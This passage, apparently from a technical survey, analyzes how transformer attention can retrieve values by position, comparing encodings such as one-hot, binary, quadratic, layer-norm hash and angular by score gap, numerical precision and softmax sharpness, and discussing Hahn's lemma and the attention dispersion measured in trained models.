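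Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with layer normalization, a step that most transformers already contain. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. Its usual purpose is to keep training stable. Here it produces an encoding called the layer-norm hash, which in the *Cookbook*'s scaling is

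$$\mathrm{lh}(x) = \mathrm{LN}(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2+1}}\ (x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1).$$

The two negated coordinates make the mean 0, so layer norm only divides, which removes any positive factor that all four coordinates share. A network that has only $x/i$ and $1/i$ can therefore normalize $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ to get $\mathrm{lh}(x)$. The count of 3 is represented as (0.3, 0.1) at position 10 and as (0.15, 0.05) at position 20. Both pairs have the ratio 3 to 1, so both give $\mathrm{lh}(3)$.

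If the input begins with a special start symbol, a head can compute $1/i$ by attending evenly to the first $i$ tokens, with a value of 1 at the start symbol and 0 elsewhere. Position $j$ can also compute its own key this way, since $(1,\ 1/j,\ -1,\ -1/j)$ normalizes to $\mathrm{lh}(j)$. With a causal mask and a start symbol, the lookup therefore needs no positional encoding, and Merrill and Sabharwal's main constructions work with or without positional encodings.

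In 2019, Pérez and colleagues had already used fractions to look up positions. One query in their proof contains $1/(i+1)$ and a computed number divided by $i+1$. But their encodings also include $i$ itself, which grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal object that a transformer with layer normalization cannot represent such a number. The objection also applies to $j$ and $j^2$ in the quadratic encoding, and *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* leaves layer normalization out of its model.

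For the lookup itself, the vector at position $i$ holds $\mathrm{lh}(q_i)$, $\mathrm{lh}(i)$ and $v_i$, nine coordinates in all, and the matrices copy one block each, as with one-hot vectors. The score is

$$\mathrm{lh}(q)\cdot\mathrm{lh}(j) = \frac{4\,(qj+1)}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(j^2+1)}}.$$

It has a geometric meaning. Draw the pair $(x, 1)$ as an arrow in the plane, with $x$ measured to the right. The arrow leans $\arctan x$ away from the vertical, and the score is 4 times the cosine of the angle between the arrows for $q$ and $j$. Two different numbers never give the same direction, so the score reaches 4 only when $q = j$. That holds for negative numbers and fractions as well as for positions. In the example the scores are

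$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.578&3.960&4&3.988\\ 4&3.795&3.578&3.430\\ 3.430&3.905&3.988&4\\ 3.430&3.905&3.988&4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Hard attention again returns (9, 7, 4, 4), but the scores in each row are so close together that plain softmax gives the four positions nearly equal weight. At position 1 it returns 5.4 instead of 9, close to the four values' average of 5.5.

### How fast the gap of the hash shrinks

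Positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 lean 45, 63.4, 71.6 and 76 degrees from the vertical. Position 100 leans 89.4 degrees, and all later positions have to share the remaining 0.6. The closest competitor of position $q$ is therefore position $q+1$. The formula for the tangent of a difference gives the angle $\delta$ between them:

$$\tan\delta = \frac{(q+1)-q}{1+q(q+1)} = \frac{1}{q^2+q+1}$$

For small angles $\tan\delta$ is nearly $\delta$ and $\cos\delta$ is nearly $1-\delta^2/2$, so the gap is

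$$4\,(1-\cos\delta) \approx \frac{2}{(q^2+q+1)^2} \approx \frac{2}{q^4}.$$

The gap is $1.6\times10^{-4}$ at position 10 and $2\times10^{-8}$ at position 100. Merrill and Sabharwal divide by the vector's length instead of its standard deviation, which halves the vectors and makes these gaps a quarter as large.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the lookup fails from index 64 on because the scores of the target and the next position round to the same number, even if every earlier step is exact. This does not contradict the proofs, which use hard attention and let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length. Resolving a gap of order $1/N^4$ takes about $4\log_2 N$ bits, or 40 bits for 1,024 positions, but the 32-bit format has 24 significant bits.

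### Why the normalization must be selective

A transformer's vectors hold more than the four coordinates of one hash, and ordinary layer normalization normalizes all of a vector's coordinates together. The divisor therefore depends on the position's other contents, so layer normalization scales each key by its own factor.

In the example, each position has an index block $(q, 1, -q, -1)$, a position block $(j, 1, -j, -1)$, and its value with the value's negative, and all ten coordinates are normalized together. Up to a common factor, the scores from position 1 are then 0.51, 2.11, 0.96 and 1.84. Position 2 scores highest because its index and value are the small numbers 1 and 2, which give it a small divisor and the longest key. The other three positions also attend to position 2, so every read in the example is wrong.

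Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume what they call projected pre-norm, in which each attention or feed-forward step may apply a matrix to its input before normalizing it. The matrix can select four coordinates and set the rest to zero. The index and the position need separate normalizations because otherwise each would affect the other's scale. A result they credit to David Chiang shows that $k+1$ layers with one selective normalization each can simulate $k$ such normalizations in parallel. Chiang had also noticed that an earlier version of the paper did not match standard pre-norm transformers. The change to the architecture is small, but models in ordinary use lack it, so the hash is more useful for proofs than as a hypothesis about what trained networks do.

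Practical layer normalization also adds a constant, commonly $10^{-5}$, to the variance before taking the square root, while the hash assumes that this constant is 0. A count of 1 at position 1,000 enters as (0.001, 0.001) with a variance of only $10^{-6}$, and the constant shrinks the result to 30% of its proper length. This is harmless for a query, because scaling the whole query by one factor doesn't change which key scores highest. But a key shortened to 30% scores lower than keys that kept their full length.

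### Angles

The layer-norm hash places positions at angles that crowd together. An angular encoding chooses the angles directly. For the version of the task with a single index at the end, Kozachinskiy and colleagues encode position $j$ as $(\cos j, \sin j)$ and the index in the same way. Each position is one radian, about 57 degrees, further around the circle than the last. The score is

$$\cos q\cos j + \sin q\sin j = \cos(q-j),$$

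and it equals 1 only if $q$ and $j$ differ by a whole number of turns. One turn is $2\pi \approx 6.283$ positions. Since $\pi$ is irrational, no whole number of positions makes a whole number of turns, and the target always has the highest score.

However, some distances come very close to a whole number of turns. A distance of 44 positions is almost exactly 7 turns, which leaves a gap of $1.6\times10^{-4}$. A distance of 710 positions misses 113 turns by only 0.00006 radians, and the gap falls to about $1.8\times10^{-9}$. The proof multiplies the scores by "a sufficiently large constant" and does not need a specific value. For a sequence of more than 710 positions, raising the gap even to 1 takes a factor of about 550 million.

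If the maximum length $N$ is known, spreading the positions evenly over one full turn is much better. Position $j$ then sits at the angle $2\pi j/N$ and its closest competitors are its neighbours, so the gap is

$$1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{N} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{N^2}.$$

For 1,024 positions this is $1.9\times10^{-5}$, some ten thousand times the gap at one radian per position. For the four positions of the example, the angles are quarter turns and the scores are whole numbers:

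$$\begin{pmatrix} -1&0&1&0\\ 1&0&-1&0\\ 0&-1&0&1\\ 0&-1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the vectors have length 1 and the query for a position equals its key, no other arrangement in the plane does better, because any $N$ points on a circle include two that are at most $1/N$ of a turn apart.

Near the target, the cosine is almost a parabola. At a distance of $d$ positions the score drops by about $2\pi^2d^2/N^2$, which is the quadratic encoding's $d^2$ on a smaller scale. Multiplying the queries by $N^2/(2\pi^2)$ restores a gap of 1 between the target and its nearest neighbors, but for 1,024 positions the queries then contain numbers up to 53,000. In the quadratic encoding, the large numbers are in the keys. In both encodings the gap is $1/N^2$ of the largest scores, up to a constant factor, and the arithmetic has to be precise enough to resolve it.

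The multiplier also enlarges rounding errors, as the calculation in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) makes explicit. Its heads copy the token a fixed number of steps back, which suits angles well, because a matrix that rotates a position's own vector by $h$ steps produces the query for the position $h$ steps earlier. Writing $D$ for the number of decimal places and $A$ for the multiplier, the paper bounds the gap from below by

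$$\frac{A}{4P^2} - 8A\cdot10^{-D},$$

where the parameter $P$ enters as $N$ does in the formula for one full turn. The subtracted term is the rounding error. With $A = 64(D+1)P^2$ the main term is $16(D+1)$, and the proof assumes enough decimal places to keep the error term at or below about 0.05. For $P = 1{,}024$ that takes 12 decimal places. The 32-bit format offers about seven.

An encoding can be correct under hard attention even when the gap between the top two scores is too small to resolve in ordinary number formats. Barceló and colleagues make each position attend to the next one by placing position $i$ at the angle $\pi(1-2^{-i})/10$. The angles never pass 18 degrees, and each step is half the size of the last. A third coordinate, which alternates in sign, rules out the position itself and every other position an even number of steps away. Among the rest, the next position has the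 highest score, but the gap shrinks by a factor of four with each step along the sequence and is about $2\times10^{-14}$ at $i = 20$.

Adding coordinates quickly reduces the crowding. For example, 1,024 positions can each be encoded with two angles, one that advances by a radian per position and one that makes a single turn over the whole sequence. Positions 710 apart nearly coincide on the fast circle but are far apart on the slow one, while neighbours are close together on the slow circle but well separated on the fast one. The smallest gap is now about 0.008, more than 400 times what the slow circle gives alone. The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding uses many such circles, with the fastest turning nearly 10,000 times as fast as the slowest. Rotary encodings also use many speeds.

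### Choosing an encoding

The quadratic encoding is the simplest choice for a proof in exact arithmetic without layer normalization, and it has by far the largest gap of the fixed-width encodings. The layer-norm hash has a tiny gap, so it is worth using only when keys are counts with different denominators. Angles are preferable when coordinates must stay bounded or when the target is a fixed number of steps away. For a lookup that must run in 16-bit arithmetic, binary codes are better than all three, although they need 16 more coordinates than the quadratic encoding at 1,024 positions.

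In the table, the width counts the coordinates for the index, the position and the value together. The figures for random signs use the constant from Bhattamishra and colleagues' Theorem 1.

| Encoding | Width, $N$ = 1,024 | Score gap | Gap, $N$ = 1,024 | Largest coordinate in the encoding | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2,049 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $N$ fixed in advance |
| Random signs | 1,953 | at least 0.75 | at least 0.75 | 0.03 | a stored table or a procedure that generates the vectors |
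| Binary | 21 | 2 | 2 | 1 | bits written as +1 and −1 |
| Quadratic | 5 | 1 | 1 | $N^2$, about a million | exact squares; no layer normalization of the whole vector |
| Layer-norm hash | 9 | about $2/N^4$ | $1.8\times10^{-12}$ | below 1.42 | layer normalization of selected coordinates |
| Angular, one turn over $N$ | 5 | about $2\pi^2/N^2$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 1 | $N$ fixed in advance |
| Angular, one radian per position | 5 | irregular, shrinks with $N$ | $1.8\times10^{-9}$ | 1 | a very large multiplier under soft attention |

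## How sharp soft attention must be for the right answer

Under hard attention, every encoding in the table above returns (9, 7, 4, 4). Soft attention mixes a little of every other visible value into the result. The amount depends on how many positions compete with the target and how far below it each one scores.

### The general bound

Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores, so subtracting the target's score from all of them changes nothing. The target then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and each of the other $n-1$ positions adds at most $e^{-\gamma}$. Here $\gamma$ is the gap between the numbers that enter the softmax, after $W_Q$ has absorbed the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. The target's weight is therefore at least

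$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\gamma}},$$

and the other positions together get at most $(n-1)e^{-\gamma}$.

Hard attention gives the target 1 and the rest 0. Soft attention gives the target too little and the rest too much, by the same amount, so the differences over all positions add up to twice that amount:

$$\sum_j \big|\alpha_j^{\text{hard}} - \alpha_j^{\text{soft}}\big| \;\le\; 2(n-1)\,e^{-\gamma} \;<\; 2n\,e^{-\gamma}$$

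*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version that allows ties. If $s$ positions share the highest score, soft attention differs from average-hard attention by at most $2(n-s)e^{-\gamma}/s$. The paper uses this bound to show that attention can pick out the few bits of a long string that a function depends on.

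Doubling the length roughly doubles the bound, and raising the gap by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ halves it again. The gap therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the length. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues set the temperature to $\tau = \gamma/\ln(8N)$, which amounts to multiplying $W_Q$ by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$. The gap becomes $\ln(8N)$, and the bound becomes

$$2N\,e^{-\ln(8N)} = \frac{2N}{8N} = \frac14.$$

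If the values are bits, the output is at most 1/4 when the target holds a 0 and at least 3/4 when it holds a 1.

The factor 8 is larger than necessary, because the error in a value between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the total weight on the wrong positions, which is only half of the sum above. Bhattamishra and colleagues use vectors that guarantee a gap of 1/2, then multiply the queries by more than $2\ln(3N)$, so the gap exceeds $\ln(3N)$. For 1,024 positions, $\ln(3N)$ is 8.03, while the *Cookbook*'s formula gives 9.01.

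### From an approximate value to an exact one

A feed-forward network can remove the remaining error completely. Its usual building block is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. Two of them are enough to round a bit:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac34\right)$$

This function is 0 up to 1/4, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 3/4 onwards. An attention output of 0.89 gives $2\cdot0.64 - 2\cdot0.14 = 1$, and an output of 0.11 gives 0, so the next layer receives an exact bit.

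Retrieving a value of several bits requires no sharper attention than retrieving a single bit if each bit has its own coordinate, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction. Rounding $k$ bits takes $2k$ ReLUs, or eight for a four-bit digit.

Values stored as plain numbers can need sharper attention, because the error grows with their range. For four positions, $\ln(8N)$ is 3.47. Multiplying one-hot scores by 3.47 gives the target a weight of 32/35, or 0.91, and the example returns (8.6, 6.83, 4.17, 4.17). Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the correct (9, 7, 4, 4), but this depends partly on the values. If they were (0, 0, 9, 0), position 1 would get 8.23, which rounds to 8 instead of 9.

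Rounding plain numbers also takes a larger network than rounding their bits. Edelman and colleagues describe a network that restores any value from a finite list, provided the listed values are at least $4\delta$ apart and the error is at most $\delta$. For each listed value, four ReLUs form a bump that is 1 within $\delta$ of the value and 0 beyond $2\delta$. The digits 0 to 9 therefore take 40 ReLUs. Covering every 16-bit number takes 262,144, while rounding the 16 bits separately takes 32.

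### Competitors that add up and competitors that fade

The general bound assumes the worst case, in which all competitors score only one gap below the target, as they do with one-hot encodings. Multiplying the one-hot scores by 9.01, the value of $\ln(8N)$ for 1,024 positions, gives the target a weight of 0.89 at that length but only 0.008 at a million positions. Each competitor still has only about 1/8,185 of the target's weight, but the 999,999 competitors together outweigh the target 122 to 1, so the layer returns little more than the average of all the values. The *Cookbook*'s formula requires a multiplier of 15.9 for a million positions.

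With the quadratic encoding, a position $d$ steps from the target scores $d^2$ less than the target. Multiplying the scores by $\gamma$ makes the weights proportional to $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, a bell curve centred on the target. For $\gamma = 3$, the target gets about 0.91, each neighbour 0.045, and each position two steps away about 0.000006. Adding a million more positions doesn't change these figures.

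In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues prove a bound without $n$ under a weaker condition: the scores must fall by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the target. The competitors' weights, relative to the target's, then add up to at most a geometric series on each side,

$$2\left(e^{-\gamma} + e^{-2\gamma} + e^{-3\gamma} + \dots\right) = \frac{2e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

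and the output differs from the correct value by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value. With $\gamma = 3$ that is 0.2 times the largest value, which is close enough for bits. It is not always close enough for digits. In the example, position 1 reads the 9 at position 3, whose neighbours hold 2 and 4, and the output is 8.46. That rounds to 8. With the digits in four-bit form, no coordinate is off by more than 0.1, and the two-ReLU function recovers 1001.

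Sometimes the value to be read is the position number itself, as when Yang and colleagues turn an average back into a count. The bound just given is then useless because the largest value is $n$. At 1,024 positions, it allows an error of 204. Their Lemma 7 lowers the bound to $\tfrac32 e^{-\gamma}$, or 0.07 for $\gamma = 3$. Positions $q-1$ and $q+1$ get equal weights and their average is $q$, so their errors cancel. Some error remains only near the ends of the sequence, where one side has fewer positions than the other.

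If a later step adds several counts with whole-number coefficients, their errors add up. Yang and colleagues therefore raise the multiplier in proportion to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which keeps the total's error within 1/4.

Binary codes lie between these cases. With $B$ bits, only $B$ codes differ from the target code in exactly one place. Most differ in about half their places and score far lower. By the binomial theorem, a multiplier $g$ gives the target a weight of $1/(1+e^{-2g})^B$, so a multiplier of about 2 is enough even for a million positions.

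The next table lists the multiplier each encoding needs to give the target a weight of 3/4 in the worst case. The figures for random signs are upper bounds based on the guaranteed gap of 0.75.

| Encoding | Multiplier, $N$ = 1,024 | Multiplier, $N$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Random signs | at most 10.7 | at most 19.9 |
| Binary | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Quadratic | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Angular, one turn over $N$ | about 95,000 | about $9\times10^{10}$ |
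| Layer-norm hash | about $10^{12}$ | about $10^{24}$ |

### Hahn's obstacle

None of these encodings gives a soft lookup that works at every length with one fixed set of parameters and bounded numbers. Michael Hahn proved a lemma that rules this out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019; journal version 2020). In a soft-attention transformer, changing one input token other than the last changes the final output at the last position by at most $O(1/n)$, a constant divided by the input length $n$. Yang and colleagues state the conditions for this bound. The number and values of the parameters must not depend on $n$, the positional encodings must be bounded, and the operations that process each position separately must be Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

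With fixed matrices and bounded vectors, the attention scores all lie in a range of some fixed width $\delta$, so no position can get more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight. Replacing a token therefore changes what any other position receives from it by $O(1/n)$. The Lipschitz steps multiply that change by at most a constant, and the same reasoning applies in the next layer. The last token is an exception because its own vector passes directly into the output.

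In a lookup with a single index at the end, flipping the target's bit should flip the output from 0 to 1. By the lemma, the output can change by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$, so the lookup must fail once the input is long enough. It can still succeed up to any chosen length, since $C$ grows with $e^{\delta}$. One-hot, random and binary encodings do not contradict the lemma either, because their width grows with $N$, so a longer maximum length requires a different network.

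PARITY is the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Hahn concluded that as strings get longer, a soft-attention transformer's predictions of the next symbol become no better than chance, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A recurrent network can avoid this problem by flipping its stored state with each 1.

The lemma limits the size of the difference between two outputs but doesn't determine whether the larger one is on the correct side. Yang and colleagues recount that Chiang and Cholak built a soft-attention transformer for PARITY in 2022 whose margin between "yes" and "no" outputs shrinks towards 0 as the input grows. This makes it a poor basis for further computation, because a part of a network that produces bits $1/n$ apart is incompatible with a next part that expects them to be 1 apart.

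### Four ways round it, and their costs

Each of the escapes that Yang and colleagues list gives up one of the lemma's conditions.

Lowering the temperature as the input grows keeps the encodings bounded and needs no extra parameters. Suppose the scores have a gap $\gamma$ and the layer multiplies them by $s\ln n$. The competitors' combined weight is then at most $n\cdot n^{-s\gamma} = n^{1-s\gamma}$ times the target's, a ratio that shrinks with length if $s\gamma$ exceeds 1. In the one-hot case with $s = 1.3$, the multiplier at 1,024 positions is 9.01 and the target's weight is 0.89, as before. At a million positions the multiplier is 18 and the weight is 0.98, compared with 0.008 if the multiplier had stayed at 9.01.

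The layer needs the input length, although under a causal mask it can use the current position number instead. Bounded encodings of fixed width are a larger problem, because the gap between the correct position's score and the next highest shrinks as the input gets longer. If the encoding makes one full turn over $n$ positions, for example, the multiplier on the scores must grow as $n^2$, and rounding errors grow with it.

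Rounding removes errors between layers, but a fixed ReLU network is Lipschitz. The two-ReLU function above has a slope of at most 2, so it cannot restore a difference that has shrunk to $1/n$. Finer rounding needs a larger network. Yang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ can round to $p$ bits only if $(2m)^{\ell} \ge 2^p$. For 10 bits, one layer needs a width of at least 512, and two layers need at least 16 each. They use this bound to criticize a 2024 construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, which rounds to a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. With a fixed number of layers, its rounding network must widen as a power of $n$.

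Layer normalization can magnify a small difference by any factor if the constant added to the variance is 0. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and does the same to numbers a million times smaller. Since it acts on all coordinates at once, Yang and colleagues first clip every coordinate to $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, and normalization then makes each one $+1$ or $-1$. This discards everything in the vector except the signs. With the usual constant of $10^{-5}$, the magnification is at most about 316, and Hahn's lemma applies again.

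Magnifying also helps only when the small number has the right sign. In the one-hot lookup over a million positions with the multiplier at 9.01, the target's bit moves the output by 0.008, while the other bits together can move it by 0.99, and magnifying the output magnifies both effects. Because all one-hot competitors have equal weights, a second head that attends evenly to all positions could supply a background to subtract. The remainder would be 0.008 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, which layer normalization could then separate. If an encoding gives competitors unequal weights, subtracting a plain average would leave part of the background in the output.

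The quadratic lookup can keep its multiplier at 3 for any sequence length because its keys contain the unbounded term $j^2$, which has the consequences for number formats and layer normalization described earlier. A length-dependent temperature and a growing encoding can substitute for each other. When Yang and colleagues multiply the keys of their count lookup by $n$ instead of lowering the temperature, the encodings grow from order $n^2$ to order $n^3$, or about a billion at 1,024 positions. To attend to the previous or next position, they need only bounded encodings at temperature $1/n$, or encodings of order $n$ at temperature 1.

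If the maximum length is known, binary codes with a multiplier of 2 or 3 and a two-ReLU rounding step avoid all these drawbacks except the extra width. The workarounds matter mainly for proofs about a single transformer that handles inputs of every length.

### Turning any average-hard transformer into a soft one

Many published constructions do more than look up an index, and most assume average-hard attention. Softmax approaches average-hard attention as the temperature approaches 0. Because a transformer is a composition of continuous functions, its output also approaches the hard version's output. This argument does not establish how low the temperature must be.

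Yang and colleagues answer this with a general theorem. Take an average-hard transformer whose smallest gap on inputs of length $n$ is $\gamma(n)$, and let $x_{\max}(n)$ be the largest coordinate in its input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. Replacing hard attention with softmax, and leaving every parameter as it was, changes the output by no more than a chosen tolerance if the temperature satisfies

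$$\frac{1}{\tau(n)} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma(n)}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{\gamma(n)}\right).$$

The tolerance may itself shrink with length, as fast as any fixed power of $1/n$.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors accumulate. If the vectors entering a layer are off by $\epsilon$, the vectors leaving it are off by at most

$$K\,x_{\max}\left(n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x_{\max}}{\tau}\,\epsilon\right)$$

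for some constant $K$. The first term is the new error from softmax, and the second is the old error, which a lower temperature makes worse. But the first term falls exponentially as the temperature drops, while the second grows only in proportion to $1/\tau$, so a low enough temperature keeps the total small through any fixed number of layers. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. A chain of lookups that read bits can avoid this growth by rounding after each layer, which an arbitrary transformer cannot do because its values need not come from a finite list.

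The same paper lists the gaps of several existing constructions. The last column below follows from the theorem when the input vectors grow no faster than a power of $n$.

| Construction | Gap | Multiplier $1/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the last bit written to a one-bit memory | $1/n$ | order $n\log n$ |
| Following a chain of induction-head steps | at least of order $1/n^2$ | order $n^2\log n$ |
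| Programs in S-RASP, a small language for functions on strings | at least of order $1/n^3$ | order $n^3\log n$ |

S-RASP programs can check whether brackets of several types match, among other tasks. A general method is not always the best one. For chains of induction-head steps, Yang and colleagues obtain a temperature of $1/n$ by describing the task in a temporal logic and translating the formula into a transformer. The quadratic lookup's constant gap is unusually large compared with the other gaps in the table, and the layer-norm hash's gap of $1/n^4$ is unusually small.

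### When rounding makes soft attention exact

On real hardware, a softmax weight can be exactly 0. Yang and colleagues note that if $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ rounds to zero, softmax and average-hard attention become the same function. Software usually subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, as Bhattamishra and colleagues mention, so the target contributes exactly 1 and a competitor at distance $\gamma$ contributes $e^{-\gamma}$. The competitor's contribution rounds to zero when it is less than half the smallest positive number the format can hold.

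| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap that makes a competitor's weight 0 | Same, if the hardware has no subnormal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | $2^{-24}$ | 17.3 | 9.7 |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-133}$ | 92.9 | 87.3 |
| float32 | $2^{-149}$ | 104.0 | 87.3 |

Subnormal numbers are very small numbers stored with reduced precision, and some hardware replaces them with 0 to save time. The two 16-bit formats differ so much because bfloat16 uses more of its bits for range.

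These gaps do not depend on the length of the input, since each competitor's weight rounds to zero on its own. A binary lookup has a gap of 2, so multiplying its scores by 52 or slightly more makes it exact in float32 at any length for which there are enough codes. Hahn's lemma does not apply because rounding is not continuous. The computed scores must still have the required gap, which rules out the layer-norm hash and most angular encodings at useful lengths.

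Soft attention can return an exact answer even when the competitors' weights are above 0. If the values are $-1$ and $+1$, a float32 sum rounds to the correct value when the competitors' total weight is below $2^{-26}$. A gap of 25 is enough for this at 1,024 positions. With values 0 and 1, the same gap returns an exact 1, but a 0 can come out as about $10^{-8}$. The two-ReLU function removes this error.

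### How far attention spreads in practice

Trained models do not need such large multipliers, and measurements suggest that they don't use them. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) study how attention weights spread out as the number of items $n$ grows, which they call dispersion. They prove that if all scores lie in a range of width $\delta$ and the temperature is $\theta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta/\theta}/n$ and $e^{\delta/\theta}/n$. They also show that scores are bounded in any transformer with a finite set of possible input vectors, so every head eventually disperses. This result does not cover encodings that grow with position or a temperature that falls with length.

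The word "eventually" matters here because $e^{\delta}$ can be enormous. The paper therefore also reports the range of scores in two of Google's open-weight language models, measured on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the range varied across heads from 2.28 to 14.78, with an average of 5.69. In Gemma 7B, it varied from 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82.

A head with the average score range in Gemma 2B cannot give any one of 4,000 tokens more than about 7% of its attention. The head with the widest range could at best give one token among about 870,000 a weight of 3/4. These figures are upper limits because the range measures the distance from the highest score to the lowest, and the competitors that matter are usually much closer to the top. A few heads could therefore be very sharp, but a typical head could not. None of the ranges is close to the gap of 104 that would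 make attention exact in float32.

Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why training keeps the range of scores small. The gradient that would push the other scores further down almost vanishes once a head is sharp, and noise in the training labels discourages very large parameters. Sharp attention needs large parameters because the range cannot exceed twice the product of the largest stretching factors of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and the lengths of the vectors they act on. Layer normalization limits those lengths when it comes just before the attention step.

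In their main experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set of at most 16. The head concentrated on the largest item at the set sizes it had seen in training, but its weights became more even as the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of items. Gemma 2B showed a similar trend when asked for the maximum of a list. The entropy of its first-layer heads, a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention, rose as the list got longer.

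Finding a maximum is harder in this respect than looking up an index, because the two largest numbers get closer together as more are drawn from the same range. For $n$ numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they differ by $1/(n+1)$ on average. As $n$ grows, the head has more competitors and a smaller gap, whereas the gap in a one-hot, binary or quadratic lookup stays the same. The experiment confirms that softmax disperses, but it probably overstates how fast an index lookup would degrade. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ebrahimi and colleagues as having observed dispersion in random-access lookups, which is more direct evidence.

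Switching a trained model to hard attention tends to make results worse, because on larger inputs the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, and hard attention then ignores the right one altogether. Veličković and colleagues instead propose an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the softmax at inference time, and call it an "ad-hoc" technique. Even a moderate reduction in temperature has a large effect because the temperature is in the exponent. For a range $\delta$ of 5.69, $e^{\delta/\theta}$ is about 300 at temperature $\theta = 1$ and about 88,000 at $\theta = 1/2$. But with any fixed lower limit on the temperature, attention still disperses once the input is large enough.

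A multiplier that grows with $\ln n$ removes that limit. Chiang and Cholak (2022) and Ken Nakanishi's *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) both tested temperatures of order $1/\log n$. According to Yang and colleagues, both found that this can help models handle longer inputs than they saw in training. By the calculation above, it should help an index lookup with a constant gap, because the target's weight rises with length once $s\gamma$ exceeds 1. A logarithmic factor is too small for finding a maximum among ever closer numbers, which would require a multiplier that grows at least in proportion to $n$.

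## Computing the index and chaining lookups

In the running example, the input includes each position's index. Most programs have to compute the index first, from a count, arithmetic on positions, or an earlier lookup.

### From an average to a count

A causally masked head with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ set to zero attends equally to the first $i$ positions, so it returns a count $c$ over them only as the average $c/i$. A ReLU feed-forward network cannot multiply this average by $i$ to recover $c$, because it computes only piecewise linear functions, and the product of two variables is not piecewise linear.

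The quadratic lookup that Yang and colleagues use in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* does the multiplication: its query is proportional to $(c/i,\ 1/i)$, and each position hands over its own number. Take the values (7, 2, 9, 4) and count those greater than 3. Three of the four qualify, so the average at position 4 is 3/4 and the query is (3/4, 1/4). The scores for positions 1 to 4 are

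$$1.25,\quad 2,\quad 2.25,\quad 2.$$

Position 3 has the highest attention score and supplies the value 3. With the multiplier 3 and the temperature $1/n = 1/4$ that the proof uses, soft attention returns 2.99999. The next layer can use this 3 as an index to retrieve the 9.

The mask never hides the target, because a count over the first $i$ positions is at most $i$. A count of 0 must be handled separately, since there is no position 0. Yang and colleagues test for this case by looking up $c+1$ instead.

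Position $j$ can store a flag for whether $j$ is odd instead of storing $j$ itself. Looking up the position that matches the count of 1s then retrieves whether the count is odd, which solves PARITY with one average and one lookup. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the count is 3, and position 3 stores the flag "odd". Hahn's lemma does not rule this out, because the temperature falls as the input grows.

### Arithmetic on positions

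In *Transformers as Transducers*, Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024) compute indices by addition and subtraction. One of their examples reverses each stretch of text between bars, so that |ab|cde| becomes |ba|edc|. Each position $i$ finds the nearest bar on its left, at position $l$, and the nearest on its right, at position $r$, then looks up the symbol at position $l + r - i$. The letter c is at position 5, between bars at 4 and 8, so position 5 looks up position $4+8-5 = 7$, which holds the e.

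The construction stores every number $k$ as $k/n$. The denominator is the same at all positions, so a feed-forward network can add and subtract these numbers exactly. A ReLU turns negative results into 0. If a sum exceeds the last position number, the quadratic score peaks at the last position, so a lookup replaces the sum with that position's number.

However, storing smaller numbers also makes the gaps between scores smaller. Storing $k/n$ divides the quadratic scores by $n^2$, and recovering a running total from an average divides them by roughly $i$ as well. These divisions partly explain the gap of order $1/n^3$ listed earlier for S-RASP, the language of this paper.

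### Reading the previous position

Setting $q_i = i-1$ reads the previous position. In the example, this gives 7, 2 and 9 at positions 2, 3 and 4. Position 1 has no predecessor. With the quadratic encoding, its index of 0 makes it attend to itself, so a feed-forward step has to overwrite the result.

This lookup always reads the previous position, so the encoding doesn't have to tell all positions apart. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues use a single coordinate equal to $-1$ at odd positions and $+1$ at even ones. Two causally masked heads break ties by choosing the rightmost position. One head scores even positions higher, and the other scores odd positions higher. The latest position whose parity differs from that of $i$ is $i-1$, so the head that favors the opposite parity reads from $i-1$. A feed-forward step uses the sign at position $i$ to select that head's output.

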